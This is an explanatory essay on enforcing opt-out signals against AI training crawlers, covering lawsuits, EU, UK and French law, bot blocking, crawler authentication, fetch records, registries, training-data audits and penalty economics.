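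Reddit needs to show that Anthropic agreed to its terms. A person who opens an account clicks to accept them, but a crawler that requests public pages doesn't. In January 2024 a federal judge ruled for the data seller Bright Data on this point, finding that Meta's terms did not prohibit scraping public pages while logged out. Contract claims can also conflict with copyright law. Later that year another judge dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, reasoning that X was trying to create a private copyright system over posts that belonged to its users. Anthropic raised a version of this argument when it had Reddit's case moved to federal court. Since then, much of the dispute has been about which court should hear the case, and there appears to have been no judgment on the merits.

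Reddit's second lawsuit, from October 2025, is closer to a test of section 1201. It accuses Perplexity and three data-collection companies, including SerpApi, of evading Google's system for blocking bots to take Reddit posts from its search results. Reddit created a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and says the post's contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. Google sued SerpApi that December. Both lawsuits concern a barrier designed to stop bots, so they avoid the weakness that defeated Ziff Davis. Neither case seems to have reached a final judgment.

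Even if Reddit won both cases, robots.txt would gain little legal force. The first win would establish that a contract binds a company that has accepted it. The second would establish that a developer may not get around a technical block by buying data from someone who bypassed it. That would close one way for a developer to respect a site's signal with its own crawler and still obtain the pages.

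### Britain regulates the recipient

Britain's copyright exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies protected works in Britain for commercial training normally needs a licence, whether or not the owner has set a signal. In theory this protects owners better than the European system, but developers can train elsewhere. Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stable Diffusion during its 2025 trial in London because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

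In December 2024 the UK government proposed a version of the European rule, with a broad copyright exception and a right to opt out. Only 3% of respondents to the main consultation questionnaire supported the proposal, while 88% wanted developers to obtain licences in every case. Creators had organised a campaign, so these figures don't measure public opinion, but they made the plan politically difficult. In March 2026 the government reported that it no longer had a preferred option. It does not appear to have put a replacement before Parliament.

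The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has moved faster. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which lets it set rules specifically for Google. In 2026 it required Google to let publishers withhold their content from its AI features and from AI training without being ranked lower in search results. If Google breaks this conduct requirement, the CMA can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

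The CMA's requirement addresses a problem that copyright law barely addresses: a publisher that refuses Google can lose its search traffic. The CMA didn't need to show a link to a past violation, which Judge Mehta had found missing in the American search case, because its powers come from Google's position in the market. For the same reason, the requirement covers only Google's dealings with British users and publishers and doesn't bind other developers.

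The European Commission is examining the same kind of control. In December 2025, it opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, reports that the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's opt-out for AI search, with answers due by 28 August. The Code of Practice already encourages but does not require signatories with search engines to ensure that a reservation doesn't harm a site's indexing.

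### Who is bound, and who has paid

The position in early December 2026 is as follows:

| Legal basis | Whom a signal binds | What can happen if they ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| EU copyright directive, Article 4(3) | Anyone copying works in the EU for mining, except for scientific research under Article 3 | The rightholder can sue for infringement |
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(c) | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | The Commission can fine them or restrict the model |
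| US copyright law and the DMCA | Nobody, on the strength of the signal alone | Possibly higher damages if the copying is infringing anyway |
| UK conduct requirement | Google | The CMA can fine it |

The table omits the four large developers' promises about the shared training token. Enforcement of the token itself remains voluntary, as Abu-Fadel stresses, but European law could still make it binding. If a publisher uses the token to refuse training and a court accepts it as machine-readable, Article 4(3) would apply even to a developer that had never promised to read it. The four companies' public support for the token would also make it hard for any of them to argue that their software couldn't interpret it.

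The nearest thing to a penalty came before most of these rules existed, in March 2024, when the French competition authority fined Google €250 million for breaking commitments to news publishers. The breaches included failings in negotiations over payment and the use of publishers' content to train Bard, Gemini's predecessor, without telling them. The authority also criticised Google because, until it introduced Google-Extended in September 2023, publishers could not refuse this use without affecting how their content appeared in other Google services. Google was therefore penalised partly for not offering a signal.

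Other payments have been for conduct that no signal addressed. Anthropic's settlement with authors concerned pirated books. A Munich court held OpenAI liable in November 2025 because its models had memorised German song lyrics and could reproduce them. In both cases the claimants had specific evidence to show a judge, either a record of downloads or a chatbot's output. When a developer ignores a publisher's reservation, the publisher usually has neither, and Like Company's dolphin case suggests that a claim about training does not get far without such evidence.

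## What would make the signals enforceable

Publishers who don't trust crawlers to obey a refusal can block them. Whether a refusal is preserved during data processing and followed in training depends on records that only developers and their suppliers can keep, and on whether anyone can check those records and penalise violations.

### Blocking in the network

A site can refuse to send a crawler the page instead of asking it to stay away. Cloudflare's customers can do this with the robots.txt file they already have. *Robotcop* (Martinho, Allen and Duarte) explains that Cloudflare's software parses the file, compares its rules with the requests AI bots make, and counts the violations. The site owner can then click a button to turn the rules into a firewall rule, and Cloudflare's network will reject the forbidden requests.

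A firewall can block crawlers that ignore a publisher's signals, but only if it recognises them. A fetcher that poses as an ordinary browser, as Grok's did in tests, may get through. A firewall also cannot enforce a policy token such as Google-Extended, because no crawler sends requests under that name.

A blocklist also has to name every unwanted bot. Some publishers have therefore switched to allowlists, which refuse every bot they don't name. Dow Jones did this in May 2026. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that the Journal's list has more than 60 entries. Three are for OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with News Corp, Dow Jones's parent company. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers now disallow bots by default.

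The Journal's allowlist is in robots.txt, so it is still a request. But it also covers crawlers that don't exist yet. HowardsHome benefited in Amsterdam from a file that named only other companies' crawlers, and a newcomer could not do the same with an allowlist. Rules for unnamed crawlers don't count as a refusal under the shared training token, however, so a publisher with an allowlist still has to add the token separately.

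Reuters combines a robots.txt allowlist with some enforcement on its servers, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. People Inc., a magazine publisher, blocked about 2,100 user-agent names before it adopted an allowlist and more than 30,000 afterward. Its head of innovation, Lindsay Van Kirk, doesn't expect to stop every scraper. The aim is to make scraping slower and more expensive by adding two seconds to most scrapers' requests and forcing some to pay for proxy networks that route traffic through home internet connections.

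The delay alone is probably a weak deterrent. A scraper that fetches 100,000 pages one at a time would lose about 2.3 days, but with 100 simultaneous connections it would lose 33 minutes. Proxy fees are harder to avoid because they grow with the amount of data.

Blocking bots can be cheap for a large publisher. Alphonse Hardel of Reuters told Digiday that the savings from serving fewer bots can almost cover the blocking vendor's fee. But blocking can also disrupt a publisher's own distribution. People Inc. accidentally broke all its email syndication for about five minutes because it had forgotten that the syndication services check links automatically before publishing.

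### Signed requests and paid crawling

A site that wants to admit some crawlers has to know which ones are genuine. Since 2025 an IETF working group called Web Bot Auth has been developing a way for crawlers to prove their identity with cryptographic signatures. The crawler's operator publishes one key on its website and keeps a matching key secret. The crawler uses the secret key to sign each request, and the receiving site checks the signature against the published key. A scraper that calls itself GPTBot would fail this check because it doesn't have OpenAI's secret key.

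If crawlers signed their requests, server logs would be much better evidence of violations, because an operator couldn't blame a signed request on an impostor. Signatures wouldn't expose a scraper whose operator wants to stay anonymous, because the operator can leave its requests unsigned. A site can't reject all unsigned requests without also rejecting its human readers, so it would still have to guess which unsigned visitors are bots.

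Cloudflare began testing a payment system, pay per crawl, in July 2025. When a crawler requests a page, the server can respond with the status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The crawler can repeat the request with an agreement to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money for the site. The system needs to verify each crawler's identity because otherwise one crawler's requests could be charged to another.

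At a hypothetical price of one cent a page, a developer would pay $200 for 20,000 articles from the Harbour Gazette and $100 million for 10 billion pages across the web. The income would be negligible for the Gazette, but a small developer could not afford the total. The fee also covers only fetching the page, and whether the developer may train on it depends on the terms of the sale. If the regional portal offers the same article free, the developer has little reason to pay the Gazette.

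### Archives, researchers and small developers

Blocking can also shut out archives and datasets that have nothing to do with AI. By May 2026, more than 340 local news outlets were limiting the Internet Archive's access to their journalism, according to a Nieman Lab report that Deck links to. If a local paper closes and nobody has archived its website, its articles may be lost permanently. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, notes that blocking Common Crawl keeps a site out of all Common Crawl datasets, many of which are unrelated to AI.

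A publisher could let the archive copy its pages and block only developers, but developers can take the pages from the archive. A signal that allowed archiving but not training would solve this problem if developers obeyed it. Publishers who don't trust developers to obey it have a reason to block the archive too, so weak signals cause some of the harm to archives.

Compulsory identification could also harm researchers. Someone investigating whether a shop shows different prices to different visitors can't do it under a name the shop recognises. Creative Commons told the European Commission in October 2026 that it supports bot identification with privacy and public-interest safeguards, provided that deceptive bots can't exploit those safeguards.

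Allowlists favour companies that can negotiate. OpenAI can reach an agreement with News Corp, but a start-up or a university would have to approach hundreds of publishers, most of which have little reason to answer. Large developers may also hold pages they collected before publishers restricted access, which a newcomer can no longer get.

### A record for every fetch

For a refusal to survive after collection, the developer has to store it with the page. The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a non-binding resolution, includes a demand that AI providers keep detailed records of their crawling. The IETF drafts define what a signal means but don't require such a record. A simple one might look like this, if the Gazette let crawlers fetch its ferry article but refused training:

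```
address:      harbourgazette.example/ferry-timetables
fetched:      2026-02-03 09:14 UTC
collected by: developer's own crawler
signal:       Content-Usage: train-ai=n
found in:     HTTP header
fingerprint:  7c41e0
```

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the text, so identical texts have the same one. When the developer's software extracts the article, it discards the header, but the refusal remains in the record. The article then passes the language and quality filters. During deduplication, the software finds two more texts with the fingerprint 7c41e0. One came from the regional portal and the other from the web archive's May 2024 capture, and neither record contains a signal.

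Ordinary deduplication could now keep the portal's copy and delete the Gazette's, along with its refusal. To prevent this, the software has to combine all three copies' signals before deleting any copy. If the most restrictive signal applies to the whole group, the developer drops all three and logs the reason. The Gazette's refusal then keeps every collected copy out of training, including those from other addresses.

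Storing the records would cost very little. At 300 bytes each, those for 10 billion pages would take up 3 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Rebuilding the software so that every step preserves the record would cost more. Common Crawl's raw files already contain part of the information, because they include the headers each site sent, but its text-only files don't.

Preserving a signal doesn't make anyone act on it. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, cite research that found CommonPool, a large collection of images and captions, contained hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices that software could still find.

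### Conflicting copies, late refusals and data sellers

When copies of a text carry different signals, following the most restrictive one is a simple rule, but it would let anyone block the use of a text by reposting it with a refusal. A manufacturer might want AI assistants to know its product descriptions, while thousands of Shoptet shops repeat those descriptions on pages that refuse training by default. Under this rule, the platform's default would override the manufacturer's preference. Counting only the rightholder's signal would be fairer, but web pages rarely identify the rightholder in a form software can check.

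One compromise is to let a refusal cover other copies of a text unless somebody shows a better claim to it. The manufacturer could then restore its descriptions by publishing an explicit permission on its own site. If a developer bought a licence from a portal to train on the Gazette's article, that licence could override the refusal for that developer. This would require a process for settling disputes, and developers would probably drop most disputed texts rather than pay for that process.

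Refusals made after collection need a cut-off date, such as the one Apertus's developers chose for their retroactive filter. A general rule could require every developer to check its stored pages against current robots.txt files shortly before each training run, which requires downloading one small file per site. But someone who buys an expired domain could refuse or permit the use of pages a previous owner wrote. The date in the fetch record would help separate the two owners' pages.

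Developers could also require a record from anyone who supplies them with data, and reject pages without one. This would address the complaint that a crawler's compliance means little if its operator buys the same pages elsewhere. However, dishonest sellers could fake records, and a strict rule would exclude most existing datasets, including ones academic researchers depend on. Phasing the rule in, starting with newly collected data, would avoid much of that harm but leave older copies in use.

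### Registries that recognise a work

A registry would let an author opt out of AI training once for all copies of a work. In July, officials were finalising a study of a registry based on content fingerprints, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). Creative Commons has proposed an EU registry of opt-outs, and the European Parliament suggested that the EU's intellectual property office could manage a short list of standard formats.

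Exact fingerprints fail when someone changes a single comma, so a registry needs fuzzy matching. One common method compares short runs of words. A 600-word article contains 596 overlapping five-word sequences. If the portal cuts the last 100 words, the two versions share 496 of 596 distinct sequences, or 83%, so a registry that requires 80% overlap would match them. If the portal cut 150 words, the overlap would fall to 75% and the registry would miss the copy.

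Lowering the threshold to 70% would catch the shorter version, but it would also catch more articles by different newspapers that repeat the same press release. Translations and paraphrases share almost no sequences with the original, so this method would miss them at any sensible threshold. Developers already use similar comparisons for deduplication, so checking a training set against a registry would add work but wouldn't require a new kind of system.

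Registration can't become a condition of copyright protection, because the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, forbids such formalities. The European Commission therefore describes the registry as a complement to other ways of refusing. A voluntary registry may attract few individual authors, since site owners seldom turn on a refusal setting that their platform offers. Platforms and collecting societies could register works in bulk, as partner platforms did for most of the images in Spawning's registry, but the choice might again be theirs rather than the author's. A registry also has to stop people from registering works they don't own.

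### Inspecting developers' records

The EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers since August 2026. The European Parliament also wants a trusted intermediary that would notify rightholders when a developer uses their work and have the power to check whether developers disclose everything they should. The European Commission has so far only recommended that developers answer rightholders' questions about particular websites.

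If an inspector draws 10,000 documents at random from a training set and none has a valid refusal, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of all the documents have one. That would show that the developer isn't ignoring refusals wholesale. But 0.03% of 10 billion documents is still 3 million, enough to contain everything that many small publishers have ever published. To protect those publishers, the inspector would also need to search the training set for particular works.

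Both checks depend on the developer handing over the real training set. Planted text offers some protection against a substituted set, because auditors test the model itself. Such tests need many copies of the text, which a regulator could supply by placing one random string on pages whose signals disallow training, across hundreds of cooperating sites. Nobody appears to have published such an audit.

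The European Parliament suggests a simpler arrangement, in which developers would have to leave rightholders' watermarks intact and provide a tool for finding them in training material. A publisher could then search for its mark directly instead of inferring its presence from the model's behaviour. The developer would still control the tool, so someone would have to test it with marks known to be in the data.

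### Proofs of training data

Cryptography could commit a developer to one training dataset. Before training, the developer would calculate a code called a hash for every document. It would combine the hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until a single hash remained, and publish that hash. Changing any document would change the published hash, so the developer could not swap the dataset later without detection. With 10 billion documents, the developer could prove that one document was included by revealing about 34 hashes.

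The developer could also prove that an exact text was absent if it sorted the document hashes before combining them. It would reveal the two adjacent hashes between which the text's hash would have fallen. This wouldn't show that a slightly edited copy was absent.

A published hash doesn't prove that the developer trained on that dataset and nothing else. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed that the developer save copies of the model during training and let a verifier rerun selected stretches to check whether training one copy on the same data produces the next. They tested this mainly on small language models. The verifier needs access to the data and hardware that can rerun parts of the training. For the most capable models, this would be expensive and would expose trade secrets.

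Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the exposure by letting a developer prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) produced such proofs for the training of an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. Each training step, on 16 images, took about 15 minutes to prove. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and large language models have thousands of times as many parameters. Proving may have become faster since 2024, but these demonstrations were very far from the scale of a leading model.

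Even a perfect proof would show only which dataset the model was trained on. It wouldn't show that the developer had read the refusals correctly, or that none of its machine-written training text paraphrased refused articles. Inspecting ordinary records is less elegant but could begin much sooner.

### What a penalty is worth

Suppose a developer has annual turnover of €20 billion, and ignoring refusals is worth €40 million to it in better performance, saved licence fees and avoided filtering costs. If it cares only about money, it will comply when

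p × F > V

where p is the chance that a violation leads to a penalty, F is the size of the penalty and V is the value of ignoring the refusals. The AI Act's maximum fine for this developer is 3% of turnover, or €600 million.

| Chance of a penalty | Penalty | Expected cost | Cheaper for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | €200 million | €4 million | Ignoring refusals |
| 2% | €600 million | €12 million | Ignoring refusals |
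| 10% | €200 million | €20 million | Ignoring refusals |
| 10% | €600 million | €60 million | Complying |
| 25% | €200 million | €50 million | Complying |

Doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect in the formula as doubling its size, but the law limits the size. With a 2% chance, the penalty would have to exceed €2 billion, or 10% of turnover, to outweigh the €40 million. At the AI Act's maximum penalty, a chance of about 7% is enough. Regulators also rarely impose the maximum, and a huge fine on one developer in fifty would look arbitrary to that developer.

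Detecting more violations would cost money too, because someone has to keep the records and pay the inspectors. But those records would also help honest developers find their own mistakes before training, when removing an article is easy. A larger fine doesn't help a developer that doesn't know it holds text covered by a refusal.

The value of the data matters as much as the penalty. In the Swiss experiments, small models trained without refused pages lost almost no general knowledge. If ignoring refusals were worth only €5 million, a 2% chance of the maximum fine would make complying cheaper. Enforcement is therefore hardest for specialised archives that developers can't easily replace. Companies also care about their reputations and private lawsuits, so the formula probably understates their reasons to comply.

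### Who has to prove what

A violation leads to a penalty only if somebody suspects it and can prove it. If rightholders suspect 40% of violations but can prove only 5% of those, a violation has a 2% chance of being penalized. If they could prove 50% of the violations they suspect, the chance would be 20%. With damages fixed at €300 million, the developer's expected cost would rise from €6 million to €60 million.

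Legislators have tried to make the signals enforceable by changing the burden of proof. Under the version of the French bill in the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), a court in a civil case would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work once some indication made this plausible. The indication could come from how the provider developed or deployed the system, or from the system's output. The provider could rebut the presumption with evidence. The rule would also apply to cases already in progress.

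The bill is not law. Senators introduced it in December 2025, after national talks between rightholders and AI providers had failed (Sénat, *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA*). France's Conseil d'État, which advises on draft laws, gave it a generally favourable opinion in March (Szczepanski, 2026, *Presumption of AI Use of Protected Works*). The Senate passed it unanimously in April. A committee of the lower house approved a compromise amendment on 18 November (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*), but the next day the full house ran out of time to examine the bill (Journal du Net, 2026, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*).

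The main objection is that providers would have no practical way to rebut the presumption, because they cannot prove a negative. The statement attached to one amendment in the Assemblée nationale argued that this would make their defence illusory and could breach constitutional and European limits on presumptions. Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion piece, adds that the law would multiply lawsuits and penalise French AI companies. Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026) reports that Mistral, the leading French developer, and the trade body Afnum oppose the bill. Industry groups have also warned that some models could leave France, but Boero (2026), in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*, notes that they gave no examples.

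A developer with complete fetch records could prove much of its case by searching its training set for the work, showing the result to a court-appointed expert, and producing the log entry that recorded the exclusion. The British Copyright Council's *Rightsholders gain a significantly stronger litigation position* describes this pressure to keep traceable records as a benefit of the bill. The objection is much stronger for models trained before anyone expected developers to keep such records, and those are the models that the rule for cases in progress would affect.

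The bill concerns use in general and doesn't mention signals. Bothorel (2026), in *Amendement N°AC8*, proposed limiting the presumption to works whose owners had validly opted out, which would give rightholders a good reason to set a signal. The limit would change little for content that a developer collected lawfully, since European law usually permits training on unreserved works. But a novelist whose books a developer took from a pirate library would lose the benefit of the presumption, even though the novelist had no way to post a refusal there.

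The European Parliament adopted its resolution on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. It favours a presumption that, unlike the French one, applies when a developer isn't fully transparent about what it used. A developer could avoid the presumption by publishing an itemised list of every protected work in its training data. Most web pages contain protected text, so the list could have billions of entries, and this test may not be fairer than the French one. The resolution would also make the developer pay a successful rightholder's reasonable legal costs, which matters to people who can't afford to sue.

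French deputies rejected a weaker form of this exchange. *Amendement N°AC9* (Bothorel, 2026) would have exempted providers from the presumption if they met the AI Act's transparency duties. Those duties require only a general summary of the training data, so most authors still would not have learned whether the data included their work.

The European Commission has not committed to either version. In its July reply, it promised to investigate ways to strengthen rightholders' position in enforcement, and it then consulted on copyright and AI until 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

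A presumption might help Like Company in its case against Google. Szpunar saw no evidence of training but accepted that Gemini had presumably used the company's articles to answer questions. Under the French test, the company might argue that Gemini's answer also made training plausible. Google could reply that live retrieval explains the answer just as well, and a court would have to decide whether that prevented the presumption from arising.

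### Deleting data and models

An order to delete a model would be a much heavier penalty than most fines. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a developer can't cure unlawful training afterwards by filtering the model's answers or making it "unlearn" a work. In their view, the infringement is complete when the developer copies the work, even if the altered model behaves exactly like one that never trained on it. They conclude that remedies may have to apply to the model itself, and that developers should be able to prove compliance before training starts.

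Utsunomiya and colleagues' point about timing is persuasive, but it depends on their assumption that the training was unlawful. The judge in Bartz v. Anthropic, by contrast, found that training on purchased books was fair use. Their argument is stronger in Europe when a developer has copied a work whose rights were validly reserved.

In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with its own users' pictures. Few other businesses depended on those models. Anthropic's settlement with authors, by contrast, required it to destroy the pirated files but not its models.

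Deleting a leading language model over the Gazette's ferry article would be so disproportionate that no court would order it, so the threat would not deter developers. A more credible order would require the developer to delete the refused text and every stored copy, exclude it from the next training run, and let an inspector confirm this. The existing model would keep what it had learned until the developer replaced it. For systematic violations, a court or regulator could restrict sales of the model until the developer had trained a replacement.

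### Consent first, payment, or free use

Some critics think fixing opt-out signals is the wrong goal. Hutiri and colleagues, who work at Sony AI, argue that opt-out amounts to opting everyone in by default, because developers treat silence as permission. An author can't find every copy of a work or keep up with every new AI system. A single yes or no also doesn't suit a song with several singers, a songwriter and a producer, who may each hold rights and want different things.

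They propose asking for consent when someone uses the model as well as when a developer trains it. Rightholders would set conditions in advance, and a software agent would check each user's request against them. A musician might allow a student to imitate a song for a class but refuse an advertiser. This would give creators more control over what a model produces, but a rightholder who objects to training would still need a way to keep the work out of the data. Sony also owns a large music catalogue, so it would benefit from a system that made developers ask first.

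The default for sites that state no preference would matter far more than the syntax of the signals. If the default were refusal, the great majority of sites, which now state none, would be closed to training, and probably few of their owners would open them. An opt-in rule would also make training data easier to inspect, because any document without a consent record would be a violation. But it would favour developers that can afford large licensed collections, and a developer willing to ignore a refusal could also ignore the absence of consent.

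A compulsory payment would need neither signals nor proof that a company had used a particular work. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, prefers a tax to the French presumption, according to Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d'auteur* (2026), a machine-written summary of reporting by the news site Next. A predictable tax would suit a company that fears lawsuits. Creative Commons supports a levy that would finance a fund for openly available information without giving each author a right to payment. A shared fund would avoid much of the difficult work of dividing money among millions of authors. But neither scheme would help someone who wants to refuse the use of their work for training. Te Hiku Media, for example, declined to sell its Māori recordings, so a payment would not have met its objection.

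EFF argues the opposite, that collecting public text for training is lawful and should remain so. It reasons that researchers have long used software to collect web pages for studies of censorship, malware and language, and that AI training relies on the same freedom. EFF doesn't set opt-out signals on its own site because it wants its information to spread, including through AI models' answers. It still supports giving site owners a way to state a preference, and in an early guide to blocking ChatGPT and Google's Bard, it urged other AI companies to honour such requests.

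Free use would help researchers and small developers that can't buy licences, and it would spare everyone the cost of registries and inspections. But publishers who object could still use firewalls, and without an enforceable signal they would have more reason to block archives and researchers too.
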